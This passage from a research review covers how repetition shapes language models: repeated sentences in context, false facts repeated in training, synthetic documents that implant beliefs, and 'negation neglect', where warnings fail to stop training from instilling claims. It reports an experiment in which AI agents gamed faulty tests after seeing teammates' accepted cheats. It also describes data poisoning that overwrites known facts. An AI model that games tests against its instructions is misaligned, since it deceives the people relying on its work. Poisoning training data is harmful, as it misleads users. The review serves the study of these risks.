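Another account starts from the well-known tendency of language models to get stuck repeating a sentence. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) investigated this by feeding a model up to 100 copies of a sentence and measuring the probability of each word in the next copy. After a single repeat, more than 90% of the words became more probable. The average probability then rose almost steadily with the number of copies until it reached a ceiling. It rose faster for sentences that were more probable from the start, but even strings of random words became more probable with each copy.

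Only 0.02% of sentences in the training text repeated the one before, so the model had not simply learned such loops from that text. The researchers suspect that it had learned a shortcut, which was to continue as an earlier passage did when the latest words matched that passage. They reduced the looping by finetuning the model on repeated sentences with a penalty that taught it to make each further copy less likely than the last.

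Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, extended this to models with up to 65 billion weights. Repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of the final letter from 0.03 to almost 1. They then kept only two words of each sentence the same and replaced the rest with new random words at every repeat. After several repeats, the probability of the second word still rose from about 0 to 0.4 if it directly followed the first, and to 0.2 if other words stood between them. The effect was stronger in larger models.

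Their explanation is that models learn this from being trained to predict ordinary writing, which has the same property. In the English Wikipedia, the more often a word has occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to occur again.

In-context learning might then be many of these small links working together. They can produce the right format, since the word "Answer" comes to predict one of four letters, but they can also mislead the model. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B five multiple-choice examples before each test question. With ordinary examples, it correctly answered 60% of the questions whose answer was D. When they rearranged the options so that D was correct in every example, its accuracy on those questions rose to 77%, but its accuracy on the others fell from 64% to 58%.

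### Copies and varied examples

The two accounts seem to make different predictions about identical examples. If many-shot jailbreaking works through links between words, exact copies should have the largest effect, because every word in them is reinforced by all the words before it. Varied examples should have an effect only through the parts they share. A Bayesian reader should learn little from a copy, because ten copies of one question with its wrong answer suggest only that this question gets this answer, while ten different questions with wrong answers suggest a general rule.

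The Bayesian formulas do not capture that difference. Arora and colleagues derived theirs by assuming that all the examples are identical and equally informative, which is convenient for describing averages. Applied literally, the formulas would give ten copies of a newspaper report the same weight as ten separate reports.

Exact copies clearly have strong effects on what models write, as seen in the experiments with repeated sentences, Fastowski and Kasneci's ten copies of a false sentence, and the duplicated tables of Schuster and colleagues. But we can't use these results to decide between the accounts, because a Bayesian reader who had seen ten copies of a text would also expect an eleventh. Similarly, anyone who notices that the answer has been D five times has some reason to guess D again.

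Evidence from harmless tasks suggests that new information matters more than the number of examples when a model has to apply a pattern to new cases. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* reports that GPT-3 did better on a sentence-completion task with ten independent short examples than with five, but that making five examples longer closed about 56% of the gap. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) found that more examples steadily helped 11 open models sort texts into categories, perhaps because the examples covered more of the categories, which numbered 150 in one task. More examples made little difference in translation and some kinds of reasoning.

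Zou and colleagues also removed a tenth of the examples, either those most like the test question or those least like it. For sorting texts, removing the most similar examples hurt performance much more. For summarising and mathematics, it hardly mattered which tenth they removed. So performance on the sorting tasks depended on the few examples that resembled the question, not just on the number of examples.

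Across studies of attacks, examples from many topics also worked on a new topic, but examples from a single topic did not.

One result does favour the account based on links between words. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that performance suffered when they grouped examples with the same answer together. A Bayesian reader would draw the same conclusion from independent examples in any order. But a long run of one answer just before the question could easily mislead a model in which recent repetitions reinforce each other. The same paper also found, however, that random changes of order matter less as the number of examples grows.

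The accounts are probably compatible. Bayes' rule describes what a good predictor would conclude from the examples, and links between repeated words may be part of how a network approximates that conclusion. Where the accounts' predictions differ, as they do for copied examples and for the order of examples, the models often behave less like that good predictor.

### When one example is enough

Hundreds of examples are necessary only if the starting odds are very low or each example is weak. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied much newer models in a setting where one example was often enough. AI agents had to solve programming problems that each came with a faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told them to report any problem they could not solve as specified. Each agent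 could also open a record of its teammates' code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests.

The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

The first cheat shown to GPT-4.1 multiplied its odds of cheating by about 60, and the next two together multiplied them by about another 2.5. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs that showed it an accepted cheat.

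These examples conveyed permission and a method as well as a pattern. The label "accepted" amounts to a claim about what the system allows, and the teammate's code shows how to pass a test that no correct program can pass. Vaid tried to separate the effects of permission and method. The share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68% when the record also said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Permission also had an effect without any example. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence.

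But permission can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 cheated anyway. They had still learned a method that worked on the test. Many-shot jailbreaking is different because its examples do not contain the answer to the final request.

In the experiment where Vaid checked for copying, every agent that cheated wrote its own code instead of reusing a teammate's word for word. Reinforcement of repeated words could explain their behavior only if it worked on something more abstract than the wording.

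A warning from an honest agent in the team chat helped much less when the cheat was marked "accepted" in the record. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

The effect also carried over to new problems within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect disappeared without the earlier context, as one would expect, since the model's weights had not changed.

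## False facts repeated in further training

Unlike repetition in the context, repetition in training text changes a model's weights. Later training can undo that change, because each step adjusts the same weights to fit new text.

### How a repeated fact builds up and fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed this process step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the pretraining (the main round of training) of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about fictional subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. In one run, each passage appeared ten times in identical words, 100 training steps apart. In another, it appeared in ten paraphrases, and in a third only once.

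The researchers tracked the probability of key phrases in test sentences that copied a passage, reworded it, or combined facts from several parts of it. In all three kinds of sentence, the phrases became more probable straight after each exposure to the passage and then less probable until the next one. The first exposure had the largest effect, as it does on people's truth ratings.

Forgetting followed a simple rule:

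share of the gain lost between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log(t₂ / t₁)

The steps are counted from shortly after the last exposure. The model loses as much of its gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. A larger *a* means faster forgetting. In a 7-billion-parameter model already pretrained on about 500 billion tokens, *a* for sentences copied from the passages was 0.25 after exact repetition and 0.21 after paraphrases.

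Exact copies raised all three probabilities more at first, but the model also forgot facts faster after copies, which cancelled most of that advantage by the end of the experiment. The difference in forgetting was less clear later in pretraining. At the last stage tested, the model forgot combined facts slightly faster after paraphrases than after copies.

If a model loses the whole gain from each exposure to a fact before it sees the fact again, it can't learn the fact, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why models know so little about obscure subjects. They also found that with 128 texts per training step instead of 2,048, each exposure had a larger effect but the model forgot faster. Further training often uses small batches, so a test straight afterward may overstate how long a false claim will last.

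How often a fact appears in training only partly determines whether a model can recall it. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a model with 1 billion weights through pretraining and found that the model recalled frequent facts better overall. But the model forgot some facts that had just appeared more than 1,000 times in its training data and learned some that had appeared no more than ten times.

### Replacing facts a model already knows

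The fictional facts about Mars did not compete with answers already stored in the weights. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) tested whether repetition can replace facts that a model has already learned. The study used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights and 52 facts, drawn partly from a collection of general-knowledge questions that psychologists also use to study the illusory truth effect. Each fact had a plausible false alternative, such as a ball instead of a puck for the rubber object that hockey players hit, or the tiger instead of the cheetah for the fastest animal.

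The researchers turned both versions into texts in many styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, and trained the models on these texts alone. The poison ratio was the share of texts that gave the false version. They measured belief as a preference between the two answers:

preference = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

If a model gives "puck" a probability of 0.6 and "ball" a probability of 0.02, the preference is log 30, or 3.4. If training swaps the two probabilities, the preference becomes −3.4. The researchers also had the models write answers and classified each one as true, false or neither. The table's last column gives a version of the preference based on the first token of each answer, averaged over the 52 facts.

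| Poison ratio | False answers, all model sizes | Final preference, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5–9% | about +3 to +4 |
| 0.5 | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 0.9 | over 55% | −4.5 |
| 1.0 | over 55% | −7.3 |

The share of answers that were neither true nor false stayed roughly between 25% and 35%, so the false answers mostly replaced true ones. Larger models were no less prone to false answers, and the 7B model had the highest rate, about 64%.

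This experiment can't isolate the effect of repetition, because the total amount of text was about the same at every ratio. Raising the ratio from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the number of false statements by 1.8, but it also removes four fifths of the true ones. To measure repetition alone, researchers would have to keep the number of true statements fixed and vary only the number of false ones.

The written answers fit an explanation based on relative frequency fairly well. At a ratio of 0.1, the 3B model gave 8% false answers and 64% true ones, so 11% of its clear answers were false. At 0.5, that share was between 36% and 51% for the four models. A model that reproduced the proportions in its training text would give 10% and 50%. The models' prior knowledge seems to have protected them only a little, though they still answered some questions correctly even when every text was false.

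Churina and colleagues also report that the models' preferences stayed the same for long stretches of training and then switched quickly to the false answers. When all the training texts were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 80 texts per fact, though some answers had changed within 100 steps. The researchers interpret this as a critical threshold of exposure. But some of the abruptness comes from counting wrong preferences, which records only which answer is more probable. A preference that fell steadily from +3 to −3 would appear unchanged until it crossed zero.

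### Late layers and partial repair

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a method called the logit lens estimates which next token each layer's activity favours. In the 3B model, which has 36 layers, the preference for false answers appeared mainly in the last 12. For example, when asked for the fastest animal, the model favoured the cheetah until about layer 28 and then strongly favoured the tiger.

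Churina and colleagues suggest that the training may have damaged how the model finally selects an answer more than it damaged the stored knowledge. The averages support this only weakly, because the average preference in the middle layers was close to zero even early in training. The lens therefore showed little knowledge there that could have survived.

Activation patching, which replaces a layer's activity in the poisoned model with the activity from a clean version, restored the correct preference for up to 56.8% of the facts. Patching late layers again worked best, which is partly to be expected, since activity copied from a late layer already contains much of the clean model's answer. Patching is of little practical use as a defence here, because a developer with a clean version could use that instead.

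At first, the false answers came with fluent explanations. One 7B model's output stated that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons (it has two). Later in training, the false answers remained, but many explanations turned into endless repetition or fragments resembling social media posts. When prompted to explain why Marseille is the capital of France, a 3B model instead generated a request for restaurant tips.

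Training on a narrow set of short texts may have caused most of this decline. Churina and colleagues attribute a large drop on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to the false facts, but the 3B model had lost about as much by the end of a control run without them. The researchers did not train the poisoned models on other text afterwards, so their results don't show how long the false answers would last.

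### Frequency and agreement between false claims

The idea that a model learns the more frequent of two conflicting claims in its training data is older than this experiment. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, attribute it to Kang and Choi (2023). Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a version of it on models trained from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and wrong solutions.

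When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule and were as common as the correct ones, models of every size showed no preference for the correct ones. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%.

Random errors were less successful. To measure this, Krestnikov calculated how much of the probability went to the correct solution:

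share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)]

If correct and wrong solutions are equally common, a model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50%. Models with 86 million weights scored 59% when the errors were random, while smaller models did not favor correct solutions on the same data.

The more common method compares the correct solution with just one error, which greatly exaggerates a model's preference for truth. Suppose half the training texts are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten different errors. A model that copies these proportions gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05, so the correct answer scores higher in every comparison even though the model has no preference for truth. By this method, the same models with 86 million weights preferred the correct solution 87% of the time.

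The effect of false texts therefore depends on whether they agree as well as on how many there are. A thousand texts that repeat one false story all raise the probability of the same answer, whereas different errors would spread the effect across many answers. Krestnikov also found that models did not filter out consistent errors in altered Wikipedia text, such as replacing every mention of France with Japan. These models were small and trained on artificial mixtures, so the result is better evidence about the training method than about any product in use.

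A fact's frequency in earlier training also affects how easily a prompt can override it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models and found that they were generally more likely to keep the memorised answer when the subject was frequent in their training data, though this varied between model families. Churina and colleagues found the reverse in further training, where common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. They tested only 52 facts, so the result may reflect the particular competing answers they chose.

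### Forty thousand documents about one claim

A wrong answer to a quiz question is weak evidence of belief. Slocum and colleagues used much harder tests to study synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that present a chosen claim as true.

For each claim, the researchers wrote a description of a world in which it was true, with supporting details and consequences. Another model generated 40,000 documents consistent with that description, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

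They repeated this for 24 claims in four groups: claims about events after the model's original training data ended, claims about earlier events, subtle technical errors, and what they call egregious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

The researchers used three kinds of test to measure how deeply a model believed a claim. The first tested generality, or whether the model used the claim in tasks that did not mention it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, might be asked to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The second tested robustness. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that supported the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The third examined the model's internal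 activity.

The researchers compared the method with prompting, using the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts for each claim. Prompted models used the claim in tasks and estimates much as the finetuned models did, but often abandoned it when challenged. The finetuned models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, citing details from the invented world. Another method, which directly edits the stored link between two concepts, did poorly on nearly all the tests.

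More reasoning didn't help the finetuned models reject the false facts either. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B generate up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning and told it to look for contradictions. Its answers hardly changed, and it switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still chose 450°F.

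Training implanted egregious claims much less firmly. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model assigned to a false answer predicted how well training would implant it, and explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Similarly, repetition changes people's answers least when a falsehood is blatant.

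These results explain how Churina and colleagues could get models to call Marseille the capital of France. Their main test was a direct question. Even a model trained on an egregious claim can answer direct questions as if the claim were true, although it does less well on stricter tests. In one case, such a model's answers to direct questions fit the claim 80% of the time.

The scoring also makes the implanted beliefs look somewhat firmer than they are. A language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. The finetuned models declined to answer 20% of direct questions about events after their original training data ended. A score based on the remaining answers doesn't measure how often a model was unsure.

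### Belief, role-play and side effects

Slocum and colleagues tested the models with linear probes, simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. A probe trained on ordinary facts usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same for claims supplied in a prompt, which the models easily abandoned, so this test is a poor measure of how deeply a model holds a belief.

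A stricter probe was trained on implanted claims, both true and false, and tested on a claim it had not seen. In Llama 3.1 8B, it still identified most of the false claims. But it failed on all the false claims about later events and on three of the five about earlier ones, which suggests that the model represented these much like real knowledge. The model did not necessarily disbelieve the false claims that the probe identified. The generated documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected a trace of that style.

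*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model with an implanted belief may be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against role-play. When they told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, it kept up the pretence on direct questions but did badly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. The finetuned models did much better. Belief in the false law of gravity, however, clearly depended on context.

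Sutradhar and Roger later trained 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. When challenged, these models stuck to their claims more often than the model that had learned to accept any claim in a marked part of its prompt. Their internal activity showed no sign that they rejected the claim they had been trained on, though it still marked other false claims as false.

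However, the models trained on a single false claim were much worse than the original model at telling real things from fictional ones. These models still did about as well as the original on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Sutradhar and Roger had asked the models to classify 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, including Hogwarts and an invented river called the Ondari. Repeating one false claim thousands of times can evidently change a model's judgement of things the documents never mentioned.

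Repetition also made the claims more prominent in the models' answers. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on the generated documents brought up the claim in answers to distantly related questions. When the researchers asked what false information a model had recently learned, it sometimes named the claim, but it did so about as often when they asked for true information, so naming the claim was not evidence that the model believed it. Mixing in ordinary web pages and marking the generated documents with a special prefix removed most of this added prominence while largely preserving the belief.

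### Copies, variety and apparent sources

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to find out what made the method work. The false beliefs usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Adding more helped mainly with egregious claims and on the harder tests.

Many of those documents could be exact repeats. When the researchers kept the amount of training fixed but repeated a much smaller set of documents, models adopted the more plausible claims just as well. For one egregious claim, however, replacing 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones reduced the belief rate on direct questions from 80% to 50%. Verbatim repetition can therefore replace much of the new text when a claim is plausible, but varied text helps when a claim conflicts with basic knowledge.

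In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how different they were. The sets ranged from paraphrases of a single description to documents that came from many different prompts. Variety made little difference to how models answered direct questions, but it greatly improved their results on the tests of generality. Paraphrases were enough to teach a model to say that cakes bake at 450°F, but varied documents made it more likely to use that temperature when planning a bakery.

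This advantage could come from apparent corroboration, since varied documents look like the work of many independent writers. It could also come from the extra information they contain. A recipe, an oven manual and a safety guide each connect the claim to different facts, which gives the model practice using it. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Another comparison suggests that sources matter less than content. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, fictional but believable, or absent, and found no clear difference in belief. If belief depended on the number of credible sources, removing them all should have weakened it. Replacing technical language with everyday words did reduce belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Stating the claim directly and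 keeping the documents consistent with one another helped most.

A more decisive experiment would keep the wording the same and attribute it either to one source or to many, as Schuster and colleagues did with tables in the context. They found that an extra copy had a far larger effect than an extra source.

However, models can learn during training to prefer one source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, 2023) replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases. They trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on statements about who each alias referred to, and on questions and answers about the aliases. One random string of letters marked statements that agreed with the answers, and another marked statements that contradicted them.

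In a second round, the model read new statements, each with one of the two markers, but no questions. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had carried the reliable marker, because the first round had trained it to learn more from such statements. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it grew with model size.

But the model had not learned a general rule about reliability. When the researchers asked it directly for the name behind an alias, it did even better with statements that carried a marker it had never seen before, and they could not explain why.

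The two studies of sources are compatible. In the experiment with aliases, the marker perfectly predicted whether a statement would help the model answer questions. A famous name in ordinary web text is a much weaker guide, since false articles also quote famous people. In addition, Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed about the claim, so the model never had to choose between sources. Even a notice at the top of each document saying it was false did little to weaken belief in the more plausible claims.

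## Training documents that repeat a claim while denying it

Slocum and colleagues' notices may have been too weak. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested much more emphatic ones. They invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python. For each claim, they generated about 10,000 documents that treated it as true. They then added several sentences before and after each document, warning that the story was entirely made up and that nobody should believe it. In a second version, they also put reminders around every sentence that mentioned the claim.

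The researchers finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on each claim. They measured the belief rate with 50 questions per claim. Some of these questions challenged the model, to test whether it had only learned to recite the claim.

| What the model received | Belief rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5 |
| Documents with warnings, in the context | 15.3 |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4 |
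| Training on the same documents with warnings | 88.6 |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true account | 39.9 |
| Training on documents that deny the claim within the sentence (two claims) | 0 and 7 |

The warnings removed only about 4% of the rise in belief that the documents caused. The belief rate was similar with reminders added around every sentence. Mayne and colleagues call this effect negation neglect and also found it in GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller Qwen model.

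The model mostly rejects the claims when the same documents are in its context, so it can interpret the warnings. But in that case it can still read the warnings as it answers. After training, the documents are gone, so a warning can help only if training has stored it in the weights together with the claim.

These belief rates come from answers to questions, and a model that gives a false answer does not always act on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, with 1,000 statements for each country. On direct tests, the models preferred the false capital 96–100% of the time. In a later game, a program used each model's yes-or-no answers about groups of cities to pick one city. It picked the false capital only 3–21% of the time, 2 to 14 percentage points more often than after training on true capitals.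 Mayne and colleagues' 88.6% may therefore overstate how often a model would act on the claim.

### Where the denial appears

Some documents included both the warnings and the true version of events, such as that Noah Lyles won the race. The belief rate still reached 39.9%, and it was highest for the more plausible claims.

Denying the claim within the sentence worked far better. The researchers tested this on two claims by writing new documents that described each one as a myth, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold." The belief rates were 0% and 7%.

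The 7% rate was for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, works as a dentist. The trained model denied this in open-ended answers but wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a gap. Thousands of sentences saying that Holloway was not a dentist had linked his name with the word. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict words about dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%. Most of the 7% therefore came from an association between words rather than a belief about Holloway.

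A careful reader would learn the same thing from "Sheeran did not win" as from "The following is false: Sheeran won". A denial can be weak evidence for a claim, since people seldom deny what nobody has suggested, but this evidence is too weak to explain the results. If the belief rates were probabilities, going from 2.5% to 88.6% would multiply the odds by about 300, so the warnings would have to be about 300 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. Denials within the sentence would also be weak evidence for the claim, yet they produced almost no belief.

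Training makes the sentences in the documents more probable, which helps explain the difference. When the denial is in the same sentence as the claim, the model learns to produce the denial. When the denial is in a separate sentence, the model also learns to produce an unqualified statement that Sheeran won.

Another experiment by Tian and Rizoiu fits this explanation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that more than 180 people had been arrested for arson, but police had reported taking legal action against 183 people and charging 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from these posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text, and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, the model asserted that there had been arson arrests,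 compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. The difference between 3 and 1 is too small to show whether the corrected posts did any harm.

### Fiction, low probability and forbidden behaviour

Negation neglect extends to other ways of qualifying a claim. Mayne and colleagues tested four, including labeling the claim as fiction, attributing it to an unreliable source and giving it a 3% chance of being true. In Qwen3.5-35B, the average belief rate rose from 12.0% to more than 97% with every qualifier, whether it appeared only at the start and end of the document or around every sentence about the claim.

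Models also seem to ignore other signs that a document is unreliable. Realism was only a minor factor in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, even though some of their documents contained obvious traces of machine writing, such as the placeholder "[Name Here]".

Mayne and colleagues then tested behaviour instead of claims. They wrote conversations in which an AI assistant behaved badly, and before each one they put a warning that the model should not respond like this. Qwen3-30B misbehaved about as often after training on these documents as it did after training on the same kind of conversation without warnings. The effect was strongest on questions similar to those in the training conversations, and it did not appear in every model they tested.

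This matters because developers increasingly use generated documents to teach models values. A document that shows a bad answer in order to forbid it could teach the model to give that answer. This could happen without the model coming to believe anything false, as in many-shot jailbreaking.

### A solution that training does not keep

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to predict the documents without believing them. They trained Qwen3.5-35B on documents that repeatedly warned about one claim, that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They added 150 open-ended questions about the claim to the training data, with answers from the original model that either denied the eruption or did not mention it. Training on these answers kept the model from asserting the claim.

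The model still learned to predict the documents. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same value as without the extra answers. When the researchers then removed those answers and continued training on the documents alone, the belief rate quickly rose.

So a model can fit the documents equally well whether it rejects or accepts the claim, but ordinary training moves a model that rejects it towards accepting it. Mayne and colleagues describe this as an inductive bias, a tendency of training to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The experiment is good evidence that the bias exists, but they acknowledge they have not explained where it comes from.

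Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, suggests that the warnings may fail because they make up too few of the document's tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because reminders around every sentence add much more warning text and hardly help. Another possibility is that a direct link between Sheeran and the gold medal is easier to learn than one that applies only after a warning.

In a short test that they left out of their paper, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message before each document and did not train the model to predict that paragraph. The model still learned to write the whole document, but its belief in the claim did not increase. Perhaps the paragraph already made the claim easy to predict, so training did little to store it in the weights. Sutradhar and Roger used almost the same layout to make a model accept claims in its prompt.

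### Does it happen outside finetuning?

Pretraining data contains a great deal of fiction, yet language models identify Harry Potter as fictional. Critics argue that models would confuse fact and fiction much more often if warnings and labels never affected what they learned. Negation neglect might therefore result from finetuning on thousands of documents about one claim.

Mayne and colleagues reply that many documents directly describe Harry Potter as a character in books and films. Such statements resemble denials made in the same sentence as the claim, which models do learn. One of the researchers also described, from memory, an unpublished test in which half the documents affirmed a claim and half denied it in this way. For the more outlandish claims, the belief rate ended near 0%. This informal result suggests that clear denials elsewhere in the training data can outweigh documents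 that assert a claim.

Pretraining also mixes texts on many subjects, including some that state the truth. A model that had learned Sheeran won would make worse predictions on reports that Lyles won, so training would push it to distinguish the two kinds of document. When every document is about Sheeran's victory, no true reports counteract the false claim. This could explain why adding the true account reduced belief more than warnings alone.

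Krasheninnikov and colleagues used markers of reliable statements to show that models can learn to respond to labels. Perhaps ordinary training data contains too few documents with explicit warnings to teach a model how to use the warnings. Mayne and colleagues tried to teach this on a small scale, with mixed or negative results. Sutradhar and Roger had the opposite concern, so they included some true claims in their training data to keep the model from learning to treat the marked place in the prompt as a sign of falsehood.

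Finetuning also often uses a higher learning rate, so each training step changes the weights more. Lower rates and a wider mixture of claims might give warnings more influence. Mayne and colleagues agree that this is worth testing but have not tested it.

Their experiments also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them:

output = W × x + B × A × x

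Here x is the input to one part of the network, W is a fixed matrix of weights, and A and B are smaller matrices that training changes. Their size depends on a number called the rank. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 64, A and B together contain about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many as W. Such a small addition might change what a model says about a claim without properly connecting the claim to the model's other knowledge. The results were the same at different ranks up to 64, which is some evidence against this objection, but nobody has repeated the experiment while training all the weights.

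Retracted scientific papers may be a natural example, because journals often add a retraction notice above the text and leave the rest unchanged. In rough early tests, Mayne and colleagues found that some models repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. However, the models' training data probably also included copies from before the retraction, so the tests don't show that the models learned the conclusions despite the notice.

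The researchers also trained Kimi K2.5 on documents claiming that an earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. Even when the documents carried no warnings, the model often mentioned the earthquake in its reasoning but dismissed it as something from a film such as *San Andreas*. Adding warnings did not make this much more common, and one of the researchers later suspected that the learning rate had been too low.

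This suggests that a label might work better if it ties the story to a kind of fiction the model already knows. In a small informal follow-up on a single claim, another researcher found that attributing the story to a known fiction author, or having an expert call it false, reduced belief more than a bare denial did. The researcher later concluded that differences in wording explained most of this result. Any mention of athletics or medals in the label made a large difference, so the model may have learned only to deny that particular story.

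### Changing the training signal

Penman found negation neglect in the much smaller Qwen3-8B and developed a method called Goggles to reduce it. Goggles uses small networks to alter the gradients for the matrices A and B in the formula above. Gradients determine how training changes each weight.

Penman first gave a copy of the model a prompt that identified a story as fictional and recorded its answers about the story. The Goggles networks then learned to alter the gradients so that a second copy, trained on the story without any label, would give similar answers. This took about 12 hours on 16 graphics processors, after which the networks could be used on new stories without further training.

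The table gives the percentage of answers that identified the invented content as fictional. The last two rows cover other sets of invented documents, on which the models trained for only 20 steps.

| Subject | Ordinary training, no warnings | Ordinary training, warnings | Goggles, no warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran's gold medal | 22 | 22 | 94 |
| Holloway the dentist | 30 | 0 | 76 |
| Novelists | 1 | 1 | 89 |
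| Mixed subjects | 7 | 12 | 94 |

The warnings made no consistent difference, but with Goggles the model identified most of the content as fictional. Its scores on two standard tests did not fall. The label persisted when Penman trained the model further on text that supported the claim.

Training the model directly on the labelled copy's answers worked at least as well for the first two subjects, at 95% and 100%. But unlike Goggles, that method needs new questions and answers for every subject. Both methods require the developer to know which documents are false, so neither would help against a false claim that nobody has noticed in the training data.

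### When people remember the claim but forget the warning

People can also remember a claim after forgetting that someone told them it was false. In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005) showed 32 adults aged 18–25 and 32 aged 71–86 a list of health claims, such as that aspirin destroys tooth enamel, each followed by the word "true" or "false". Participants saw each claim either once or three times, and later had to remember whether it had been true, false or not on the list. The next table gives the percentage of claims labelled false that they remembered as true.

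| Group and delay | Label shown once | Label shown three times |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, 30 minutes | 28 | 17 |
| Older adults, 3 days | 28 | 40 |
| Younger adults, 3 days | 24 | 14 |

Repeating the warning improved older adults' memory after 30 minutes but made it worse after three days. They had evidently taken in the label, but Skurnik and colleagues think their memory of it then faded faster than their sense that the claim was familiar. In a second experiment, participants saw some claims twice before learning on the third showing that they were false. Twenty minutes later, older adults remembered 35% of these claims as true, compared with 24% of the false claims they had seen only once.

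These experiments were small and had no comparison group that had never seen the claims, so they can't show that the warnings left anyone more convinced than silence would have. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) tested this with claims that were new to most people. In three experiments with 1,718 participants in total, some people saw a false claim only in a fact-check that marked it "FALSE" with a red cross. A week later, participants answered questions that tested whether they reasoned as if the claim were true.

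Across the experiments, people who had seen the fact-check scored 5.01 on average, compared with 5.06 for those who had seen nothing, where higher scores mean more reasoning from the false claims. The results were about nine times as likely if the fact-check had no effect as if it had one. So the correction did not spread the false claim, but any benefit had largely disappeared after a week. This is the closest human counterpart to training on documents with warnings, because people first encountered the claim in a text that denied it. They ended up believing it about as much as people who had seen nothing, whereas the Qwen model's belief rate rose by 86 percentage points.

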